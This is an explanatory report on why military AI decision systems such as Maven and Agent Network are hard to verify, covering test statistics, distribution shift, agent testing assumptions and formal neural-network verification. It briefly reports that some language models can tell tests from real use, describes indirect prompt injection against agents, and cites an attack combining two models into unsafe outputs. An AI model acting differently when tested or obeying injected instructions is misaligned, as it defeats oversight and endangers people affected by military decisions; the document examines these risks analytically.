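# Why military AI decision systems are hard to verify quickly, and how that raises the risk of miscalculation between rivals

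## What are algorithmic military decision systems, and what does it mean to verify one?

An algorithmic military decision system is software that supports military decisions by detecting, classifying, ranking or recommending, or that acts on its own output. Armed forces have used computers this way since the 1950s, when the United States built a computer network to track aircraft from radar returns. Engineers wrote the rules of those early systems by hand, but many systems now entering service learn from data. Developers supply many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them. In 2026 the United States used such software on a large scale in its war with Iran to identify objects in imagery and propose which weapons should strike them.

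Verifying a decision system means, roughly, establishing that it does what it should. Engineers, commanders and arms inspectors all use the word, but for different tasks and with very different deadlines.

### What goes in and what comes out

An early-warning system takes in sensor readings, such as the heat of a rocket motor in a satellite's infrared camera or the track of an object on radar. It then issues an alert, usually with a place, a time and some measure of confidence. Machine-learning software can be used at several points in this process. In a design from Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the US military, when a coarse sensor detects an anomaly, software points a sharper sensor at the same spot. *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) presents this design as a plan for the Pentagon, so it is better evidence of what vendors want to build than of what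 is in service.

A target-recognition system takes in images and labels what it finds at a location, such as a truck or a missile launcher. A decision-support system combines many such labels with the positions, weapons and fuel of friendly units, and returns a ranked list of actions a commander could take.

AI agents that assemble options for commanders differ from decision support mainly in how they get their inputs. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent chooses which databases to query and which tools to run. Nobody fixes the inputs in advance, which matters a good deal for testing.

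One product can contain several of these. The Maven Smart System does.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply AI to drone video, at a time when US drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. Its start was poor. Special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it, as Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Even once the operators had found some use for it, more than half of its detections were wrong. (That was years ago, and it tells us little about the accuracy of today's models.)

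Palantir, a data-integration company, builds the platform that grew out of the project. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called it "essentially an overlay" on sensor feeds, satellite pictures and information about troops (Al-Monitor, 2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public account of how the platform works, and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

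A strike goes through the software in roughly this order. Image-recognition models scan live satellite or drone feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target. Developers trained these models on millions of labelled images, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst reviews the label. A user then selects the target, and an algorithm recommends aircraft or other weapons to hit it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets,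 according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

Maven also has a layer of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former technology chief of the project told Manson that these models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Interpreting intent is much more ambitious than counting trucks, and there is no labelled set of true intentions to check the results against. The layer has run on Anthropic's Claude model. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from the products they supply to it. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court. A replacement model would need its own verification, even if the user's screen stayed the same.

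Maven is now in wide use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to officials at a conference in September 2026, the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, and Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or one about every four minutes on average. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. That may be true, but CSIS gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for error rates.

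### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a second system, Agent Network, with its Pacific, Southern and European regional commands as partners. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's new name) *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Agent Network builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from Lumbra, a newer company. MeriTalk reports that its first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

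The announcement states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding. It contains no test results, which is normal for a launch, but the promise is ambitious. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence-security official from outside the programme says that many defence offices are starting to deploy agents, and that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

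### Why there are no rules to read

Suppose an engineer writes a conventional air-defence program that raises an alarm if an object moves faster than a set speed and sends no friendly identification signal. An inspector can find the line with that rule, ask whether the speed is sensible, and trace every path through the program that leads to it. In practice, military code is so long that this is slow and sometimes hopeless, but each line still has a meaning that somebody intended.

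A neural network has no such lines. It is a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

In an image recogniser, the first numbers are the brightness of pixels, and the last are scores for labels such as "truck" and "launcher". The weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program compares the network's scores with the labels people gave the same pictures, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Training produces a file of weights, often millions or billions of them.

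The code that carries out the network's arithmetic is short, and anyone with training can read it. But an inspector can't learn from it when the network will label a bus as a launcher, because that depends on the weights, and no single weight stands for "bus". Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that even the most talented engineers, let alone inspectors, cannot decipher software produced by machine learning.

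A large language model is a neural network trained on text, including web pages, books and code. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Ordinary software then picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

An AI agent is a language model inside a loop. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* describes the model as "a set of learned numbers" and the rest of the agent as scaffolding, made up of tools, memory and planning loops. A person supplies a goal, and the model generates a first step, such as a query to a database of ship movements. Conventional software runs the query and adds the result to the model's text. The model then generates the next step, and this repeats until it produces a set of options. An inspector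 can read parts of the system, such as the written instructions and the log of queries, but no one can tell from reading it why the model generated one query rather than another, or what it would have generated if the first result had been slightly different.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that the companies behind the leading models, like the inspector, cannot interpret the models' internal mechanisms, so evaluators mostly feed in selected inputs and observe the outputs. Such observation is always incomplete. CSET concludes in a policy brief on AI and military decisions that nobody can guarantee that such a system will give the correct answer. Commanders who adopt one to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield therefore take on new uncertainty about the software.

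### Before fielding: does the system meet its requirements?

Verification before fielding means establishing that a system meets stated requirements before anyone uses it in operations. This requires a specification, which is a statement of what the system must and must not do that is precise enough to test or prove. An invented example is "Find at least 95 of every 100 military trucks in clear daylight imagery, with no more than one false detection per 100 square kilometres." Much of what people want from decision support and from agents is closer to "Give commanders better options", which is too vague to test or prove.

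Validation is a separate check of whether the requirements were the right ones. A recogniser might pass the truck test above and still be the wrong tool for a war in which the enemy moves its weapons in civilian trucks. Engineers would call it verified but not valid. Some writers use the term more loosely, as when CSIS describes analysts "validating" Maven's labels by confirming that a particular box contains a truck.

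Test results alone do not establish that a system is fit to field. They have to go into an assurance case, which Richard and colleagues, following earlier work, divide into claims about the system, evidence bearing on those claims, and an argument linking the two. For the truck recogniser, the claim is the 95 per cent figure and the evidence might be its score on 10,000 test pictures. The argument has to show why a score on those pictures, from those places and seasons, should hold in the country where the next war happens. The argument is easy to leave out because the claim and the score look complete without it. Richard and colleagues regard its absence as the main danger with AI agents, because testers can satisfy every process requirement and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

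Weapons programmes have traditionally had months or years for this work. For new AI models, the Pentagon's current fielding rules leave weeks.

### In use: is this output right?

Verifying an output means establishing, while the system is in use, that a particular alert, target or recommendation is correct. Even if 95 of every 100 boxes a system drew on images were correct in tests before fielding, an analyst would still have to find out whether the box on the screen is wrong.

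The time available to verify a system's output ranges from seconds to hours. A planned strike on a fixed building can allow hours to look for a second source. A moving launcher may be gone in minutes. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and a warning officer has only a small part of that to decide whether an alert is real. Agent Network adds to the time pressure because it can deliver options in seconds, while a person may need much longer to read the sources behind them.

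Vendors also use "verify" to describe automatic checks. When Tadross and Jonker write that alerting agents "autonomously verify threats", they mean that the software points a second sensor at an anomaly the first one detected. This check is fast and useful, but it helps less if both sensors fail for the same reason, such as a decoy good enough to fool both.

### Between states: is the rival's system as declared?

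In arms control, verification means that one state checks whether another's systems or conduct are as declared or agreed. Diplomats and arms inspectors used the word this way long before anyone trained a neural network for war. Mittelsteadt distinguishes this meaning from the one used in computer science. An inspector could confirm that a rival's drone contains exactly the software its government declared and still not know whether that software works.

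No inspection regime catches every violation. The usual standard for verification comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, whom Mittelsteadt quotes. Verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant breach of a treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". A regime can meet this standard while missing small violations, and even large ones for a while. Mittelsteadt adds that a regime that falls short may still deter some cheating if potential violators can't be sure of getting away with it.

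Nitze's standard requires a state to detect a violation and respond before the violator gains an advantage from it. Missile silos leave plenty of time for this, because they take many months to build and satellites can photograph the construction. But a state can change what a decision system does by loading a new file of weights, perhaps in an afternoon, without changing the outside of the weapon.

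### Why the speed of a check matters

A check that finishes after a decision cannot inform it, but it may help with later ones. A review that finds a wrong target a week later may prevent the next mistake, and a slow laboratory study may improve next year's model. Until the check is finished, a commander can trust the system's output, disregard it, or wait. Waiting is the natural choice when there is no urgency, but it is much harder when the commander believes that a rival has similar software and will not wait.

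## How much testing would it take to trust such a system, and how long does the result hold?

No one can work out what a neural network will do by reading its weights, so militaries mostly test a decision system before fielding it by running it on realistic cases and counting the failures. This works well for common errors. If an image recogniser labels about 60 per cent of objects correctly, testers need only about 400 typical pictures to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points.

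Rare failures take far more testing to detect than common ones, and in some jobs failures have to be very rare. If a missile-warning system takes a reading every minute and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 readings, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time but still raises more than one false alarm a day.

### The cost of showing that a failure is rare

Suppose testers run a system $n$ times and see no failures. Each run is independent of the others and typical of real use, and the system fails on any one run with an unknown probability $p$. The chance of $n$ clean runs is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is high, a long clean series is very unlikely, so the testers can rule out high values of $p$. By convention they rule out any value that would have produced a clean series less than 5 per cent of the time. The boundary is at

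$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and the right-hand side is almost exactly $-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this value the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. It is the best result a test of this length can give, because it is calculated for a test with no failures.

To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 29,960 runs without a failure. At 100 realistic runs a day, that takes 300 days. The Pentagon's target for fielding new AI models is 30 days, which allows 3,000 runs. If none of them failed, the bound would be just under 1 in 1,000. A system that produces 1,000 outputs a day could pass that test and still fail about once a day.

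A single failure during the test raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the testers would need over 47,000 runs to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000. They could fix the fault instead, but then they would have a new version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time and watch for failures the fix has caused.

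Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as odds. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it work for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will fail within the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 runs without a failure, the odds are even that one will occur in the next 3,000, which is three days of use at 1,000 outputs a day. An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and very little from the test.

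Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone used neural networks for targeting. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight computers required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers running one computer would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

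Few military decision systems have to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civil operators do, because the simplest and safest design may lose to a more sophisticated enemy. But even modest targets can take a lot of testing to reach. They give figures for a command-and-control system whose engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared during testing. By the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was about 289 units. By the 130th, after 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Engineers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults take longer and longer to find.

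None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can establish. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that later writers credited them with such a limit, when they had offered a way to calculate how much testing a given claim needs, so that readers could judge whether that much was feasible. The figure of 1 in 10,000 used here isn't fixed either. A commander might accept a much higher failure rate from software that counts parked trucks, and a much lower one from software that warns of a nuclear attack.

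### Why 3,000 runs may count as only 545

The $3/n$ rule requires independent runs, which testers rarely have. Realistic military scenarios take skilled people a long time to write, so a test team might write 300 and run each one 10 times. If a planning agent handles a river crossing badly on the first run, it will probably do so again on the second, so the second run adds less information than a new scenario would.

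Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which they developed for cases such as interviewing several people in the same village. If testers run each scenario $m$ times, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of $\rho$ (0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always agree), the effective number of runs is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 3,000 runs, 10 per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 5.5 and the effective number of runs is about 545. The bound on the failure rate rises from just under 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180. At 1,000 outputs a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean five or six failures a day.

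The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and testers would have to estimate the real value for each system. More repetition would barely help at that correlation. Even if the team ran each of its 300 scenarios 1,000 times, the effective number of independent tests would reach only about 600. Richard and colleagues similarly warn that when AI agents' errors are correlated, testers can get the average failure rate about right and still be far too confident in it.

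Simulation lets testers run many cases at low cost, and a recogniser can get through 30,000 pictures quickly. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but they thought testers now had to ask whether the simulation was faithful and whether the procedure that marks each result right or wrong could be trusted.

A person can label a picture of a truck in a few seconds, but marking an agent's work is much harder, because a final plan can look sound even if the agent queried the wrong database or made up a result along the way. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to grade the whole sequence of steps, so someone has to read 30,000 of these sequences. Developers have tried using a second language model as the marker. In the first benchmark that compared such markers with human experts, none did well on every type of task. Richard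 and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions the same, which raised the marker's rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. They consider model markers useful for exploring and sorting results, but less suited to certifying a system.

### Why a good result expires

Even a very long test only supports a claim about the conditions in which it was run. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions a system meets in use differ from those in which it was trained or tested. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a program's reliability can be defined only for a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and use the results to predict how reliable it would be in another.

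The problem is worse for software that learns from examples. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, describe a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain that performs poorly in jungle. They also criticise the Pentagon's technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has worked in real operations). A model can reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs that its training data did not cover.

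Published figures for Maven show the effect. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 showed that the system identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for this field. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer recognition rate.

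An average of this kind can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose a recogniser identifies 65 per cent of objects correctly in good weather and 30 per cent in bad, and one test picture in seven shows bad weather. Its overall score is 60 per cent. In a winter campaign with bad weather half the time, the same software would score 47.5 per cent.

The software may not warn users when this happens. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. According to Military Times, Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that the system was "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. Some language models can also distinguish tests from real use at least some of the time, so good behaviour in testing may not carry over to real use.

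**An enemy who adapts.** The $3/n$ rule treats inputs as if chance had picked them, and an enemy picks them on purpose. Say that a recogniser misses one truck in 10,000 because of an unusual pattern on the tarpaulin. If the enemy discovers this, it can put that pattern on every truck it owns, and a failure that was rare in testing becomes routine. Cruder methods work too. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. (He was speaking from experience and gave no test data.)

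An enemy can also attack AI agents through the documents they read, which their testers never saw. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document, and a model that later retrieves it treats them as commands. Checking the document's format does not stop this. Makers of self-driving cars also face open-ended conditions, but they can list the weather, road types and speeds that a car must handle, and sample test cases from that list. Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a comparable list for military command, where an opponent is trying to create situations that are not on it.

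No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so a system meant to recognise one has no real examples to learn from or be tested on. Its developers have to rely on test launches, exercises and simulations, and they can't check the simulations against a real attack.

Long service can sometimes supply evidence that testing can't. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A military could likewise run new warning software beside the old for several years and count its false alarms. This would be worth doing, but nearly all of the record would come from quiet days. In a crisis, when a false alarm is far more dangerous, the rival may disperse its forces, move its launchers and jam sensors, and the inputs would look different from anything in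 that record.

**Model updates.** Retraining changes a network's weights, and a change that improves its performance on one kind of input can damage it on another. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready when fielded can later become "un-ready". Sometimes the whole model has to be replaced, as with Claude in Maven. CSIS reports that President Trump gave federal agencies six months to replace it. A 300-day test of a replacement would have overrun that deadline by about four months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department will never again depend on a single model. Having several models makes supply more secure, but each one has to be tested.

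### What ordinary testing takes for granted

Richard and colleagues tried to list every assumption military testers make when they apply test results in the field. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then asked what each practice presupposes about the system under test. They identified eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

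| Group | What testers assume | What an AI agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can stand for many | The agent combines steps and tools in ways that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent picks its own sources during the run |
| Specifiability | The connected databases, tools and platforms stay the same | Connections can grow after the system has passed its tests |
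| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one steady process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | A result holds until someone declares a change to the system | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The goal stays as it was at the start | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents send one another free text, which each has to interpret |
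| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | The agent acts faster, and changes more, than the operator can follow |

A system is specifiable if testers can describe it well enough in advance to derive tests from the description. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agent recommends how to reassign units across a theatre of war. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another moves the unit that screens the main attacking force an hour before the attack, leaving that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts outputs by type would class both as "reassign a unit", check one, and assume the other was fine. The tester could add a separate class for screening units, but the danger also depends on the timing and on what the other units are doing, and nobody can list every such combination beforehand.

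A test result is stable if it stays true from one run to the next and from one month to the next. The paper imagines an agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships for a naval task group. Its memory gives each officer coming on watch an up-to-date picture, but that picture mixes actual sightings with the agent's guesses from earlier watches and does not mark which are which. Those guesses affect what the agent does next, and they did not exist when testers approved the system. Because the software version has not changed, the usual rules do not require a new test. Wiping the memory would restore the system that testers approved, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that is the reason for having the agent.

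A system is composable if testers can predict its behavior from tests of its parts. Suppose a planning agent hands supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three smaller agents. Each returns a plan that is sound by itself, but the three plans assume different timetables and positions for friendly forces. Testing the smaller agents one by one would never reveal these conflicts. Staff officers used to catch them by talking to one another, but the agent has replaced those conversations.

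In an experiment cited by Richard and colleagues, which did not involve military systems, an attacker combined two supposedly safe language models. Each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using them together. The natural remedy is to test the whole system, but the effects can be hard to detect. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a tester would need a great many runs to see them.

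Supervisability is about the operator. The unit-reassignment agent sends proposals whenever a unit's status changes, so the officer who approves them has the least time for each when the fighting is heaviest. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise when an agent gets better, but also when approving has become a habit. An evaluator who looks only at approval rates could not tell the two apart. They suggest recording every refusal and the reason for it.

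The paper has important limits. It includes no tests of its own, and it mostly infers the strain on each assumption by comparing what agents can do with what testing methods require. It relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. It also draws on interviews with about a dozen experts, chosen through personal contacts.

The eight assumptions are not all equally weak. Other researchers have measured how much language models' answers vary between runs, even at settings that users expect to give identical answers, and people's supervision of automation has been studied in experiments for decades. There is much less direct evidence about how an agent's memory would affect its work over months of military service. So the paper gives good reasons to doubt that a test result will carry over to the field, but it can't show how far a particular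 system's behavior there would differ from its test results. The paper also says that testers can still support narrower claims about agents.

### How conventional weapons differ

Militaries have always fielded weapons on incomplete tests, and they would have very little left to use if they rejected every system for that reason. A new missile may cost so much that its maker fires only a few before it enters service, and no one requires 29,960 launches without a failure. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, based their calculations on ordinary software, which has guided missiles and flown aircraft for decades without a statistical demonstration that it almost never fails. Human analysts also make mistakes, about one time in six according to the Maven figures.

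This is a strong objection, and it rules out any demand for certainty. But the engineers who test a missile have other evidence. Physical systems mostly respond smoothly to stress, so a few tests at the extremes cover a wide range in between. If a rocket motor works at −40°C and at 50°C, it will very probably work at 10°C. Engineers can also allow for what they don't know by building in a margin, making a part strong enough to bear more load than it will ever meet. Littlewood and Strigini explain that neither method generally works for software, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output, and there is often no single measure of stress to leave a margin on.

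Conventional software shares this weakness, but engineers can read it and keep the critical parts small and simple. With a neural network, they have to rely much more on tests. Browne and Bailey observe that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. They argue that a physical system may need tests in only a few conditions, but an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties.

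Copies of an AI model are also more likely to fail together than missiles are. A bad batch of fuses can spoil many missiles, but most faults from wear or manufacture affect one weapon at a time, so commanders can fire a second missile to be safe. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that causes an error in one copy is likely to cause it in all of them, and checking the result with a second copy adds little. Richard and colleagues extend this point to fleets of different products built on one or two underlying models, which could fail together for the same reason. Testing each product separately would not reveal that risk.

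## Can mathematical proof or a look inside the model replace testing?

Testing covers only the cases that testers run, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every case in a set, even an infinite one. For a neural network, someone has to specify a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for all of them. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof or for a counterexample, an input in the set for which the property fails.

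### A proof for a network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.4$$

This kind of unit, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The property to prove is that $y$ is always above 0.

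The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0 and 0.4, so $h_1$ does too, and by the same arithmetic $h_2$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The lowest possible $y$ then seems to be $0 - 0.5 + 0.4 = -0.1$, and the highest 0.7. That range includes negative numbers, so the attempt fails. But $y$ can never reach −0.1, because $h_1$ is 0 only when $x_1$ is 0.4, and $h_2$ is 0.5 only when $x_1$ is 0.6. The method misses this because it calculates the range of each unit separately, even though both units share the same inputs.

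A better method keeps the inputs as symbols. Neither unit's sum goes below 0 anywhere in this set, so both units pass their sums on unchanged:

$$y = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) + 0.4 = 0.9 - 2x_2$$

Since $x_2$ is at most 0.4, $y$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves the property for every input in the set.

If $x_2$ can instead go up to 0.44, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ can be slightly negative. $h_1$ is then 0 for some inputs and positive for others, so the verifier has to treat the two cases separately. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, the old formula still applies and $y$ is at least 0.02. If $x_1$ is smaller, $h_1$ is 0 and $y = 0.9 - x_1 - x_2$, which is again above 0.02, so the property still holds. If $x_2$ can go up to 0.5, the property fails, because $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ give $y = -0.1$.

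Each additional unit whose sign is unsettled can double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### From days to seconds

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applies mathematical proof to neural networks with exactly 300 ReLUs each. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose engineers wanted to replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, which left infinitely many possible encounters between them untested.

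Reluplex avoids most of the doubling by letting a unit temporarily break its own rule, trying to repair the violation, and splitting into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Often it needed to split on only about a tenth of the units. The work was still slow. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing and timed out on the other four. For another property, it found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the lookup table, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.

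Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one may take far longer. ReLUs can imitate "and", "or" and "not", so a logic puzzle can be rewritten as a question about what a network can output. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Nobody has found a method that does this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This result concerns the worst case, and the networks people actually build may be easier to verify.

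Verification tools can settle some questions about neural networks quickly. In the latest round of an annual contest for these tools, three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, and needed only about two seconds for many of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The contest grew from 8 teams and 16 problem sets in the main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 24 sets in 2026.

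The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. It found proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Nearly a third of the questions concern very small networks that sort sentences, and without those the share is 91 per cent. Results varied a lot from one problem set to another:

| Problem set | Parameters | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
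|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sentences | about 4,000 | 20 seconds each | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 116 seconds each | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds each | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | up to 480 seconds each | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds each | 160 of 200 |
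| VGG-16, an older image recogniser | 138 million | 6 hours in total | 18 of 18 |

Network size alone doesn't decide the outcome. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units unsettled. The transformers are a newer design with more complicated arithmetic, and the organisers of that set had removed the easy questions.

Most publicly available object detectors have between a few million and a few hundred million parameters, so a recogniser like those in Maven might fall within this range. But the contest's own detector, which draws boxes around objects as Maven's models do, works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a satellite image can be thousands of pixels wide. Language models are far outside the range. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG-16, and some later models are larger. The sentence-sorting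 problems use a language model only to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that sorts those numbers.

Verifiers are software and can have bugs too. The tool in fourth place, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That may be real progress, but few of those questions have known counterexamples, so the set may not reveal when a verifier reports proofs wrongly. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on the hardware. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This would help militaries in particular, because they would no longer have to trust the verifier.

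### What would the property be?

In most of the contest's image problems, the verifier starts with a correctly labelled picture and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every picture that differs from it only slightly, for instance by one step out of 255 in the brightness of each pixel. Such a proof is useful against an enemy who makes tiny changes to an image, but it holds only for that picture and slight variations of it. It also needs a person to label the picture first, because if the network mistakes a bus for a launcher, a verifier may well prove that it makes the same mistake after every small change to the pixels.

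The changes are usually very small. In one problem set, a robot's camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre in a room. Training a network for larger changes makes it less accurate. One network in the 2026 contest, trained with some of the best methods for making networks provable, labelled 84 per cent of small colour photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 steps in 255 would alter the correct label. In a version trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

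The ACAS Xu requirements could be written because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds, which engineers already understand. Even then, one requirement was wrong. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow, but the proof failed for 35 of the 36 networks they checked. They decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

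Proving that a target recogniser finds launchers would require a formula, written in terms of pixel values, that picks out every possible image showing a launcher and no others, from any angle, in any weather and under any netting. Anyone who could write that formula would have little need to train a network. A formula for "this is a lawful target" would be even harder to write, because lawfulness depends on who is in the building, what they use it for, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Most of that isn't in the image. Nor can anyone write "this is an attack" as a formula over radar tracks or intercepted messages, since an exercise and the opening of a war can produce the same ones. Faster verifiers would not solve this problem, because they would still need a formula to check.

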